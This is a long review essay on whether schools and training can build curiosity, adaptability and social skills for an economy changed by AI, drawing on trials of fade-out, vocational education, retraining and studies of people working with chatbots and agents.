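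Randomised trials don't support the idea that social and emotional gains last longer than cognitive ones. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues) combined 86 trials with 56,662 children and adolescents. When the two kinds of gain were equally large at the end of a programme, they faded about as much over the next 6 to 12 months. After one to two years, cognitive gains had held up slightly better, if anything. *Using experimental variation* (Hart, Botvin and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of a single early-childhood trial, estimated that about 40 percent of a cognitive gain remained after a year, compared with about 20 percent of a social-emotional one, though the social-emotional estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

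In a related study, *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025) analysed 87 trials. The average effect was 0.30 SD at the end of a programme, 0.21 SD after 6 to 12 months and 0.07 SD after one to two years. They looked for a type of programme whose effects lasted fully but found none. Of 199 effects that began above 0.20 SD, only 37 hadn't shrunk a year later, and those 37 had nothing obvious in common.

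Their results give a rough formula for predicting what will remain after 6 to 12 months:

**later effect = 0.46 × effect at the end + 0.06 SD**

An initial gain of 0.30 SD would shrink to about 0.20 SD, but a gain of 0.11 SD, like the one in Turkish children's bids, would stay about the same. So a small effect that lasts a year isn't strong evidence that a programme taught an unusually durable skill. The constant of 0.06 SD suggests that programmes also help in ways the first test didn't measure, though Watts and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect peculiarities of individual studies.

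Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) argue that in a randomised trial of an early programme, the comparison group shows what would have happened without the programme. So even if fade-out means that other children have caught up, as supporters of these programmes sometimes say, the programme's pupils are no better off on that measure than they would have been anyway. Better schooling afterwards doesn't reliably preserve the gains. In one experiment that assigned children to new classrooms each year, the benefit of a good teacher faded just as much when the next teacher was also good.

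A programme may have lasting benefits even if its effect on test scores fades. Bailey and colleagues found 29 programmes whose randomised trials had measured adult outcomes, with an average benefit of about 0.05 SD. They doubt that any single skill, such as self-control or curiosity, explains this benefit. A reading programme may give a child a larger vocabulary, more enjoyment of books and a better relationship with her teachers, and each may lead to further benefits. But Hart, Bailey and colleagues, in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, found only a loose match between programmes' early effects on skills and their effects on adults. A school therefore can't infer much about its pupils' careers from a rise in curiosity at the end of the year.

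A very cheap programme might still be worthwhile. If, to use invented figures, 5 percent of the 0.11 SD gain in curiosity survived into working life, and 1 SD of curiosity was worth 8 percent of pay, the programme would raise pay by 0.044 percent, or $22 a year for someone earning $50,000. That would quickly repay a cost of $3.47, or even a cost several times higher in a country with higher teacher salaries, but so small a gain would do little to prepare anyone for an economy changed by AI.

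### Whether curiosity complements AI

AI might raise the value of curiosity by making questions easier to pursue. A shop manager who wonders why sales fall on rainy Tuesdays can now get an analysis in minutes, which gives an advantage to people who think of such questions. But AI can also suggest questions and offer explanations nobody requested, which would help incurious people more than curious ones.

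To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to measure people's curiosity first and then randomly give some of them access to AI. They could also measure need for cognition, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Suppose that without AI, curious analysts find ten useful results a month and less curious ones find eight, while with AI they find fifteen and fourteen. The curious analysts' advantage has halved, from two results to one, so in this invented case AI is a substitute for curiosity. A survey of people who all use AI would show only that the curious ones get more done, which could easily mislead readers into concluding that AI complements curiosity.

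Curiosity has little to contribute when researchers give everyone the same well-defined assignment, because they have already supplied the question. A better test would let people choose what to investigate and follow them for months. Curiosity might also matter mainly because it leads people to try AI. In Althoff and Reichardt's model of the US labour market, nearly all of the average wage gain depended on whether less skilled workers adopted the technology. If curiosity helps mainly in this way, its advantage could disappear once everyone uses AI, and a short practical course in the tools might do as much good.

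Such an experiment would still compare people who already differ in curiosity. To learn whether schools should teach curiosity, researchers would need to follow pupils whose teachers were randomly chosen for curiosity training, as in the Turkish trials. The Mersin pupils are now about 17, but the published results follow them only into middle school, where the clearest lasting effect was on their memory for science facts. A later follow-up could compare pupils whose teachers did and did not get the training on how readily they learn unfamiliar jobs and how much they gain from using AI.

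## Adaptability

Adaptability can mean several things, including how readily someone learns an unfamiliar job. The table separates four of these meanings, using the example of a bookkeeper whose firm has automated most of her work.

| Meaning | What it would look like in the bookkeeper | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to change | She applies for work outside accounting | Questionnaires, or the choices people make after losing a job |
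| Speed of learning | She masters a new job in three months when most people need six | The time or teaching people need to reach a set standard |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | She works out what to do when a new system fails in a way nobody has explained | Tests made up of new kinds of problem |
| Skills that many jobs use | She writes clearly and can find an error in a spreadsheet | The overlap between the requirements of different occupations |

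The bookkeeper might learn fast but refuse to leave accounting, or be willing to try anything but learn slowly, so a finding about one meaning of adaptability may not hold for another. Willingness is especially easy to misjudge, because people can stay out of retraining for reasons unrelated to character. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, point to course fees, lost earnings and a lack of childcare.

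Money also affects how well people adapt. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 300 occupations on characteristics that help people through a job loss, including savings, age and transferable skills. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median. The ratings describe occupations, so they don't show how well anyone has adapted.

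### Why economists expect adaptability to pay

The economist Theodore Schultz thought that economics paid too little attention to periods of adjustment. In *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria*, Schultz (1974) argued that schooling is valuable partly because it helps people respond to economic change.

Much of the evidence on adaptability comes from farming. Where methods have been the same for generations, farmers already know what works, and schooling adds little. When new seeds and fertilisers arrive, farmers have to find out about them and judge which ones suit their land. In *Human Capital*, a review of this research, Huffman (1999) finds considerable evidence that schooling becomes valuable when methods change in this way. He also calls it a puzzle that schooling doesn't have broader direct effects in agriculture.

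Suppose a new seed adds $200 a year to a farm's profit. A farmer with more schooling than her neighbour adopts it three years earlier and earns $600 more, but her advantage ends once the neighbour adopts it too. If similar improvements arrive every twenty years, adopting them early earns her an extra $30 a year on average, or $150 if they arrive every four years.

Eric Hanushek, an economist of education at Stanford's Hoover Institution, predicts that AI will bring higher rewards for the most skilled and lower earnings for the least skilled across the whole labour market. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the American economy already pays more for skills than almost any other rich economy because it changes so fast, and skilled people cope better with change. He expects AI to speed up that change.

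He may be right, but the prediction assumes that AI won't also make it easier to adapt. If an AI adviser told both farmers about the seed on the day it went on sale and explained how to plant it, the $600 advantage would disappear. Similarly, a chatbot that explains a new accounting system as many times as needed could help slow learners more than fast ones. The research on farmers can't settle this, because those farmers had no such adviser. It also covers only ordinary schooling, not courses in adaptability.

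### Is adaptability separate from literacy and numeracy?

The largest attempt to measure adaptability directly is part of the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Its test of adaptive problem solving measures "the capacity to achieve one's goals in a dynamic situation" when no ready method is available. The previous round tested problem solving only on computers. According to the OECD's *Adult problem solving skills*, many adults couldn't take that test because they weren't familiar enough with digital devices.

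The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives an average adaptive problem-solving score of 251, with a standard deviation of 47. On average, 29 percent of adults scored in the two lowest bands. People aged 55 to 65 scored lower than younger adults.

Demombynes, who analysed the data from 30 countries for the World Bank, thinks that adaptability depends on literacy and numeracy. People's scores in adaptive problem solving had a correlation of 0.81 with literacy and 0.84 with numeracy. Once he knew people's literacy and numeracy, their age, education, employment and country added almost nothing to his predictions of their problem-solving scores. Countries' average problem-solving scores also correlated with their average scores in literacy (0.86) and numeracy (0.85).

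Demombynes exaggerates slightly in writing that literacy and numeracy are all one needs to know to predict a person's problem-solving score. The correlation of 0.84 between numeracy and problem solving means that numeracy accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in problem-solving scores. Predictions from numeracy alone would typically miss by about 25 points, or half a standard deviation. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, and some may reflect a distinct ability.

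Demombynes offers two explanations for the correlations. General test-taking ability, or some other common factor, could raise all three scores, or literacy and numeracy could enable people to solve new problems. He suspects the second explanation is at least partly true, and notes that practically nobody has low literacy and numeracy but high adaptive problem solving. However, any correlation this strong would produce that pattern, whatever its cause. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one adult in a thousand would be in the bottom quarter for numeracy and the top quarter for problem solving. Literacy may also affect problem-solving scores because people have to read the problems before they can solve them.

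The two explanations have different implications for teaching. Suppose a course raises adults' numeracy by 0.2 SD. Their adaptive problem solving should rise by about 0.17 SD if numeracy fully explains the correlation, and not at all if a common factor does. A trial that randomly assigned adults to the course and then gave them both tests could distinguish the two explanations, which a survey taken at one moment can't do.

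Schools don't need to wait for that trial to teach reading. Demombynes reports that 70 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text, and a person who can't read will struggle to retrain for most jobs under either explanation. The survey gives less support to separate lessons in adaptability, since it hasn't yet shown that the test measures much beyond what schools already try to teach. The test also covers only one of the four meanings, so someone could solve every problem on it and still refuse to change careers.

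### General and vocational education over a working life

In much of Europe, teenagers choose between a general education and a vocational one that prepares them for a particular occupation. If broad skills make people more adaptable, workers with a general education should do better relative to those with a vocational one as they age and their original occupations change. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) tested this in 11 countries with large vocational systems.

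Hanushek and colleagues used a survey from the 1990s and looked only at men, because women's employment had changed too much between generations for a fair comparison. They compared the employment gap between men with general and vocational education at different ages, then repeated the analysis with German data from 2006. The table gives the employment rate of men with a general education relative to men with a vocational one. The figures for ages 30 and 50 are calculated from the straight lines they fitted to the data.

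| Age | 11 countries, 1990s | Germany, 2006, excluding jobs usually done standing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.9 points lower | 13.6 points lower |
| 30 | 4.0 points lower | 6.4 points lower |
| 50 | 0.2 points higher | 3.8 points higher |
| 65 | 3.4 points higher | 11.5 points higher |

The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprenticeships are common. It was absent in the United States, Chile, Italy and New Zealand, which have little separate vocational schooling.

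The comparison depends on the assumption that today's young workers will fare like today's older ones as they age. If general schools used to admit abler pupils than they do now, older men with a general education would do better for that reason alone. The survey included a literacy test, so Hanushek and colleagues could check this. When they adjusted for literacy, the age at which general education overtakes vocational education rose from 49 to 54, but the pattern remained.

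Older men with vocational training might also have retired early by choice. When Hanushek and colleagues counted only men who were working or looking for work, the pattern weakened and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard across the 11 countries together. They think this understates the pattern, because many older Germans move from unemployment into early retirement. Austrian records of factory closures, which no worker chose, support their view. Among workers displaced by these closures, blue-collar workers, who tend to have more vocational training, were more likely than white-collar workers to be employed when young, but less likely after 50.

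People with a general education may keep their jobs partly because they keep learning. In the apprenticeship countries, as they got older, they became more likely than people with a vocational education to receive career-related training. That fits the idea that earlier learning prepares people for later learning, although employers may have offered them more courses.

The early advantage of vocational education lasts a long time, though these results are often cited against it. If we add up the gaps between ages 16 and 65, men with a vocational education would spend about ten months longer in work in the 11 countries, and about six months longer in Germany. This sum ignores pay, and the early advantage is the less reliable part of the estimate because different kinds of people choose each path. AI could make occupations change faster, so that the early advantage ends at 40 instead of 50.

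Later studies disagree. Hampf and Ludger Woessmann tested the same hypothesis with newer OECD data in *Vocational vs. General Education and Employment over the Life Cycle* and found the same trade-off. In 2022, however, Mikko Silliman and Hanna Virtanen compared Finnish applicants who had narrowly made or missed the admission cut-off for vocational schools. Admission to the vocational track raised applicants' incomes at least into their mid-thirties and did not make them more likely to work in jobs at risk of automation.

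The Finnish comparison is better evidence of cause, because applicants on either side of a cut-off are nearly alike. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding outright, since its subjects hadn't reached the age at which the lines cross. A 2016 Swedish study by Caroline Hall is more awkward for supporters of general education. Sweden tried out longer vocational programmes with more academic content in the late 1980s, and Hall found no evidence that this had protected the pupils from unemployment in the recession two decades later.

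### How quickly technical skills lose value

Workers in fast-changing fields may feel the problem long before they are 50. Economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how much each occupation's required skills had changed, then related this to college graduates' earnings. Engineering and computer science graduates start out earning far more than other graduates, but in an early version of the paper this advantage fell by more than half in the first decade after college.

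Deming and Noray explain this as a race between what workers learn on the job each year and what becomes obsolete. In an invented example, a software engineer starts with skills worth 100 and loses 5 percent of their value each year, while a history graduate in a slower-changing job starts at 70 and loses 3 percent a year. Both add 10 a year through learning. After ten years they have 140 and 139, so the engineer's early lead has almost disappeared.

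The engineer is still slightly ahead in this example. Studying a technical subject can be a good investment even if the skills don't last, because early earnings are high. Speed of learning also matters more in her job. If she added 12 a year instead of 10, she would have 156. But the decline in the premium doesn't prove that a general course would have made her a faster learner, and some of the decline may come from other graduates moving into management or finishing professional degrees.

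### Do specialised skills depend on general ones?

If people need general skills to acquire specialised ones, the choice between the two may be partly a false one. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues looked for such dependencies among 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge in US occupational surveys (*Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems*, 2023; published in a journal in 2025).

Their method compares how often occupations that need one skill also need another, and vice versa. Suppose that 60 of 100 occupations need mathematics, 10 need programming and 9 need both. Then 90 percent of the occupations that need programming also need mathematics, but only 15 percent of those that need mathematics also need programming. The researchers infer from this difference that programming depends on mathematics. They call a specialised skill nested if it fits into a structure of such dependencies, as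 programming and negotiation do. Repairing things is an unnested skill.

This kind of asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper says that the two probabilities would be equal if the skills were unrelated, but that's true only if both skills are equally common. If programming and mathematics were unrelated in the example, 6 occupations would need both by chance, and the probabilities would still be 60 percent and 10 percent. The researchers used a better test to classify skills as nested, comparing the real pattern with 5,000 simulations that assigned each skill to occupations at random.

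Hosseinioun and colleagues followed careers through more than 70 million job changes recorded in résumés. As people moved up, they tended to enter jobs that required more of both general and nested skills, and their skills levelled off after about five jobs. Occupations that need more nested skills pay more, but this premium almost vanishes among occupations with the same general skill requirements. The researchers therefore argue that specialisation pays mainly when general skills grow along with it.

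The Santa Fe Institute's *Nested hierarchies in job skills underscores importance of basic education* presents the finding as a reason to teach the basics. That is plausible for literacy and mathematics. In one of the study's examples, recent Hispanic immigrants to the United States lag furthest behind in the specialised skills that depend on language. Better English would very likely help them.

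The data describe what jobs require, though, rather than what any person learned, and the researchers acknowledge that they infer the order of learning. Senior jobs may demand critical thinking because seniority brings harder decisions, even if nobody reached them by studying critical thinking first. "General" here means only that many occupations list a skill, which may not be a single capability. The study is better evidence that broad skills are common in well-paid careers than that a course in them would open those careers to more people.

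### Retraining adults who have to change jobs

Retraining adults who have lost their jobs is a more direct test of whether teaching can help people adapt. The main American retraining scheme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, pays for courses and helps people search for work. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took the scheme's courses with similar people who received only job-search help. Common occupations among the AI-exposed trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview published by Harvard University (2025).

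In the first version of the study, training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,470 a quarter. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040, or 29 percent less than those who aimed elsewhere. The group that gained more was preparing for less exposed occupations, which the paper describes as "more general" training, so the result isn't evidence for courses in general skills.

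A revised version estimates that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the gains to people moving into less exposed occupations. Part of the increase may come from the tight labour market of those years, when employers were more willing to risk hiring someone with a new certificate.

Training was not randomly assigned, and the first version included only people with earnings in all six quarters examined, three before the programme and three after, so it left out trainees who never found work. Occupation records were also missing for most trainees. The estimates are encouraging, but they describe only people who found jobs, over less than a year.

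Jacobs and Canedy studied the same scheme and judged it much less favorably. They examined 23 million periods of participation. Among people with adequate records, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Participants' new jobs generally involved about as much routine work as their old ones. Wages rose for some, but people often enter such a scheme just after their earnings have dropped, and many would have recovered without it.

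The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Only about 5 percent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training, so the results mostly describe help with job searches. This small group of trainees could have benefited without changing the overall results. Jacobs and Canedy also had no comparison group, and they measured routine work instead of exposure to AI. But they cite earlier randomised trials of public training that found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. Other research they cite suggests that about 40 percent of trainees go into low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant.

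Apprenticeships had the best results in their data, though apprentices may differ from other participants. Randomised trials of sectoral programmes give stronger evidence that employers' involvement helps. These programmes train low-wage workers for specific occupations in industries that are hiring, such as health care or information technology. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four such trials and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent, mainly because people moved into better-paid occupations. In one of the trials, of Project QUEST in San Antonio, participants still earned more than the control group nine years after joining the study.

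The programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so people who can't read well or can't commit to a long course may gain less, or may never get in. The programmes also provide some training in soft skills and help with problems such as transport, so the trials can't show how much of the gain came from the occupational training. But they show that adults can change occupations successfully when they learn something an employer has already said it needs.

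No comparable trial shows that a stand-alone course in adaptability helps displaced workers move into a new career. For a 45-year-old who needs a job this year, training for a specific occupation is the better choice on present evidence, provided that there are vacancies and she has the literacy and numeracy to follow the course. Her new occupation is less likely to become obsolete during her career than a 16-year-old's, because she has fewer working years ahead. The 16-year-old has more reason to want a broad education, though the Finnish and Swedish results suggest that she could learn a trade without giving up much security.

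## Social skills and the ability to direct AI

Displaced workers will probably have to work with other people, and increasingly with AI systems, in whatever occupation they retrain for. Researchers have measured how much individuals add to the teams they join and, more recently, how much they add to the work of an AI system. Some think largely the same ability helps with both. If they are right, that ability would be unusually worth teaching, provided someone knows how to teach it.

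### Trading tasks with colleagues

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), David Deming treats teamwork as a kind of trade. In the Kenan Institute's *Q&A with David Deming*, he gives the example of two people producing an article, where the better writer writes and the better analyst handles the data. Each benefits from the other's strength, but they have to explain what they need, agree who does what and sort out misunderstandings. Deming uses "social skill" to mean whatever makes this coordination easier.

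His model has two workers, each with a social skill S between 0 and 1. When they trade a task, the share of its value that remains is the product of their skills. If both have a skill of 0.9, they lose 19 percent of the value of whatever they trade. They therefore trade only the tasks at which one of them is much better, and each does the rest alone. The parameter θ measures how much the workers' relative strengths vary from task to task.

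**share of tasks not traded = −ln(S₁ × S₂) / θ**

The table applies the model to two workers with equal overall ability and equal social skill.

| Social skill of each worker | Tasks not traded, θ = 1 | Extra output compared with working alone, θ = 1 | Tasks not traded, θ = 2 | Extra output, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 28% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 17% | 11% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 8% | 22% | 35% |
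| 0.7 | 71% | 2% | 36% | 23% |

Deming expects θ to be low in routine jobs, where there is one established way to do each task, and high in jobs such as management or consulting. Social skill should therefore pay more in less predictable work. It should also pay more for people with high cognitive skill, because it raises output by a percentage of what they could produce alone.

The American data fit these predictions fairly well. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the labour force, while jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that require a lot of both. Deming also compared two generations at ages 25 to 33 and found that social skills predicted wages and full-time employment much better for people who started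 work in the mid-2000s than for those who started in the mid-1980s. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) found that this increase was largely confined to people with a college education.

Deming's measures of social skill were crude survey answers, such as how outgoing people said they were and, for the earlier generation, how many clubs they had joined at school. Outgoing people may have other traits that employers pay for. The employment figures end in 2012, and Deming attributed them to computers still being poor at social interaction, which is much less true now.

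### People who make teams better

An outgoing person isn't necessarily a good colleague. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) measured people's contributions to teams directly. They tested participants individually on memory, visual patterns and a search for the highest value of a hidden function. Then they randomly assigned them to groups of three to work on similar problems, and later reshuffled the groups. Each of the 255 people in the final sample worked in at least three groups.

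Weidmann and Deming used individual scores to predict how each group would perform. Suppose the prediction is 50 every time, and the groups that include a certain woman score 55, 54 and 56. Her teammates keep changing, so she is the most likely reason for the extra five points. They call people like her team players. Someone who was 1 SD better as a team player raised a group's performance by 0.13 SD, about 65 percent as much as someone who was 1 SD better at the task itself.

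Team players scored higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes, but didn't differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. Their groups were more likely to keep working until time ran out. The benefit appeared even when members did their parts separately, so team players may help mainly by getting others to try harder. The groups worked together only briefly on simple problems. In a real job, colleagues would have longer to influence each other, for better or worse.

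Managing a team seems to require different skills. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with 555 people, some of whom managed the others. A manager who was 1 SD better raised team performance by 0.22 SD. The best predictors of good management were fluid intelligence and skill at allocating limited attention and resources. The researchers measured allocation skill with a game about assigning workers to tasks. Skill at recognising emotions did not strongly predict good management.

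In half of the groups, the researchers gave the manager's job to whoever most wanted it. These groups did 0.1 SD worse than groups with a randomly chosen manager, and people who were keen to manage tended to overrate their own social skills. Much of the evidence on soft skills therefore relies on self-reports that can be least accurate for the most confident people. Among 73 participants whose work histories the researchers found on LinkedIn, those who had managed 1 SD better in the laboratory received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25.

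If good teammates and good managers need different abilities, "social skills" probably covers more than one ability, even within the workplace. Course designers would have to specify which ones they want to improve.

### Leading people and leading AI agents

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) asked whether people who lead humans well also lead AI agents well. Each of their 249 leaders directed six teams of three people and six teams of three agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the human followers, and about half of the leaders worked with the AI teams first.

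The teams solved hidden-profile problems, in which each member has some clues that nobody else has seen. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish. A follower might know that it lacked yellow spotted scales, which ruled out the Yellowfish. Other clues were irrelevant. Followers could communicate only with the leader, who had to question them, combine the clues and say how likely each of five answers was. If the clues ruled out three answers, the leader should have assigned a 50 percent probability to each of the other two.

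Leaders 1 SD above average solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 10 percent for those 1 SD below average. With both human and AI followers, the better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth exchanges, but didn't write more words. A positive tone was associated with success only in human teams.

The correlation between leaders' scores with people and with AI was 0.67, or an estimated 0.81 if both tests were perfectly reliable. That estimate fell to 0.69 after the researchers controlled for hard skills, such as typing and solving similar puzzles alone. This is still high, and it suggests that questioning others and combining what they know works much the same way with people and with GPT-4o.

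The experiment doesn't show that practice with AI would make anyone a better leader of people, because it compared people who already differed and nobody received any training. Some leaders may have done well on both tests because they were intelligent or patient, or because they had spent years asking questions in other jobs.

Researchers could test transfer by coaching a random half of the leaders with AI teams and then testing all the leaders with human teams. Suppose the coaching raised scores with AI by 0.5 SD. If scores with people rose by 0.4 SD, most of the learning carried over. If they didn't rise at all, the leaders had probably learned how to get clues out of GPT-4o. The correlation before coaching could have been 0.81 in either case. Even a 0.4 SD gain with people would be near transfer, because both tests use the same kind of puzzle and the same text chat.

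The AI test could be more useful for hiring or for evaluating courses. It cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version, and the researchers didn't have to bring a group of people together. They note that few evaluations of leadership training can show whether the training caused any improvement, partly because good performance tests have been hard to run.

### What people add to a chatbot's answers

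*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) studied a more common situation, a person asking a chatbot for help. It analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an AI model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. People working alone got 55.5 percent right.

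| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by the AI alone | 71% | 39% |
| Gain for people using it, first estimate (2025) | 29 points | 23 points |
| Gain for people using it, revised estimate (November 2026) | 24 points | 16 points |
| Questions on which AI turned a wrong answer into a right one | 29% | 25% |
| Questions on which AI turned a right answer into a wrong one | 8.6% | 12.3% |

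People still quote the first estimates, which come from Riedl and Weidmann's 2025 version of the paper. The revised gains are smaller but still large. People gained from Llama even though it was worse than they were on average, and they improved on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

Conversation with the AI seems to have been important. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI system's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people working alone.

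Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with AI separately. The two abilities had a correlation of only 0.34, so the people who did best alone were not always the best with AI. However, three questions are a very short test of ability, and among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. Skill with AI therefore seems partly distinct from problem-solving ability, but it is uncertain how distinct.

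AI narrowed the performance gap between people by about 59 percent. Weaker problem-solvers gained most, partly because stronger ones had less room to improve on a multiple-choice test. In one version of the researchers' model, an extra unit of solo ability was worth less than half as much when people had AI, while skill at working with AI was worth slightly more on questions the AI was good at. On these questions, AI therefore partly substituted for people's own problem-solving ability and complemented their skill at using AI.

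### Knowing what the AI knows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another party knows and intends. Someone with good theory of mind notices that a colleague missed last week's meeting and explains what was decided. With a chatbot, the equivalent might be telling it which methods she has already tried and where she thinks the difficulty lies, instead of only pasting in the question.

Riedl and Weidmann used language models to rate how much each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI and got better replies from it. The same people also got better replies on questions where they did this more than usual, which is hard to explain by general intelligence or experience with chatbots.

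The ratings didn't clearly predict how well people did alone, and Riedl and Weidmann emphasise this contrast. But the estimate for solo work was also positive, and too imprecise to rule out a real link. A more basic problem is that the researchers rated theory of mind from the messages people wrote to the AI. A clear, complete message would probably get a better reply whether or not its writer had thought about the AI's point of view. Controls for length, effort and spelling reduce this problem but can't remove it, and Riedl and Weidmann say their study doesn't show causation.

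OpenAI and Meta released these models in 2024. Later models do far better on such questions, which leaves people less to add. If an AI system gets 98 percent of the questions right, the most useful skill is knowing when to accept its answer. Riedl and Weidmann expect better AI to raise the value of working well with it, especially across varied tasks. Their prediction is more plausible for open-ended projects, where somebody has to say what they want, than for tests with one right answer.

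### From chatbots to agents

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people who knew chatbots but were new to agents, points out that an agent can send emails, write files and run commands by itself. This makes a vague request riskier, because an agent may respond by emailing a client, whereas the user can ignore a poor paragraph from a chatbot. Research on this kind of delegation is still limited, and *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that only a few of the over 100 experiments in a 2024 review of people working with AI involved handing over decisions in a structured way.

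Some newer studies do test delegation. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, even though similar software did the bargaining, and who had written the instructions often mattered more than differences in information or code. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's own goals "machine fluency". Gender and personality also predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people, so a good negotiator may not be good at instructing an agent to negotiate.

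Research on programming gives a clearer idea of what skill at directing AI consists of. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports a study in which 100 students built small web applications by describing them to an AI agent. The students could test the results and ask for changes, but they never saw the code. Those who knew more computer science did better (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). Computer science knowledge still predicted success after the researchers controlled for general cognitive skills, which suggests that knowing the subject helps people direct AI even when they don't read or write code.

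These studies don't show whether skill with one model carries over to the next. Each person in Riedl and Weidmann's data used only one model, so the data can't show whether people who were good with one were also good with the other. The history of programming tools suggests that some of what people learn soon becomes useless. Thorgeirsson and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which programmers developed their own "syntax" for phrasing requests to an early coding model. Other researchers have since suggested that findings from that period no longer apply because the models have improved so much.

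Outdated experience with AI can even do harm. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more willing to hand over a decision if they thought the AI would get it right. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots were bad at arithmetic, and never checked again, would now waste time redoing correct sums. The habits most likely to last are those that would also help with a new colleague, such as stating the goal, supplying the background and trying a small task before a large one. That prediction is a guess until researchers follow the same people across generations of models.

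### Whether anyone can teach social skills

The most encouraging long-term result comes from Montreal. In the 1980s, researchers there took about 250 boys who had been disruptive in kindergarten and randomly assigned some of them to a two-year programme, from age seven to nine. The boys practised social skills and self-control in small groups with better-behaved classmates, and their parents received training at home. Yann Algan and colleagues used tax records to follow the boys into adulthood and reported in 2022 that the programme had raised participants' yearly employment income by about 20 percent by their late thirties.

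Few educational trials have found benefits at work thirty years later. But the programme combined several kinds of help, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from social skills. It was also for boys with serious behaviour problems, for whom staying in school and out of trouble could make a large difference to earnings. An average pupil might gain much less.

Achyuta Adhvaryu, Namrata Kala and Anant Nyshadham tested soft-skills training on adults. Women in garment factories in Bengaluru, India, applied for a course in communication, time management and similar skills, and a lottery decided who got a place. The researchers reported in a 2018 working paper that the trained women were about 20 percent more productive after the course, but their wages rose by only about 0.5 percent. Eight months after the course ended, the firm had earned back the cost of the training several times over.

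The Indian workers trained in the factory where they would use the skills, so the skills did not have to transfer far. The result also shows that a skill can be worth a good deal to an employer while adding little to the worker's pay, so a school that judged this course by its graduates' pay would have considered it a failure.

In Jordan, Matthew Groh and colleagues randomly assigned recent female community college graduates to 45 hours of training in skills such as teamwork, communication and preparing for interviews. The training had no significant effect on employment in any of three follow-up surveys, even though the provider was well regarded and the course was about twice as long as similar ones in the region. Before publishing the results, the researchers asked academics and development professionals to predict them, and most were too optimistic.

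| Programme | People trained | Last follow-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Disruptive boys aged 7 to 9 | Late thirties | Employment income about 20% higher |
| Bengaluru | Women working in garment factories | 8 months | Productivity about 20% higher, wages 0.5% higher |
| Jordan | Recent female graduates | About two years | No significant effect on employment |

One possible reason for the difference is that the Indian women already had jobs in which to use what they learned, while many of the Jordanian graduates faced a labour market with few openings for women, however well they communicated. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a course could make someone a better colleague without getting her hired. The trials and the finding that social and emotional gains in childhood usually fade about as fast as cognitive ones support training people for a particular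 setting more than they support a general course at school.

AI could make it cheaper to practise social skills. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), 25 student therapists practised on simulated patients for five weeks. They found the sessions more useful when they got feedback from the AI and also reflected on individual things they had said. The study measured how much the students thought they were learning, which they could be wrong about. A better test would be whether their real patients recovered faster.

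### Training people to use AI

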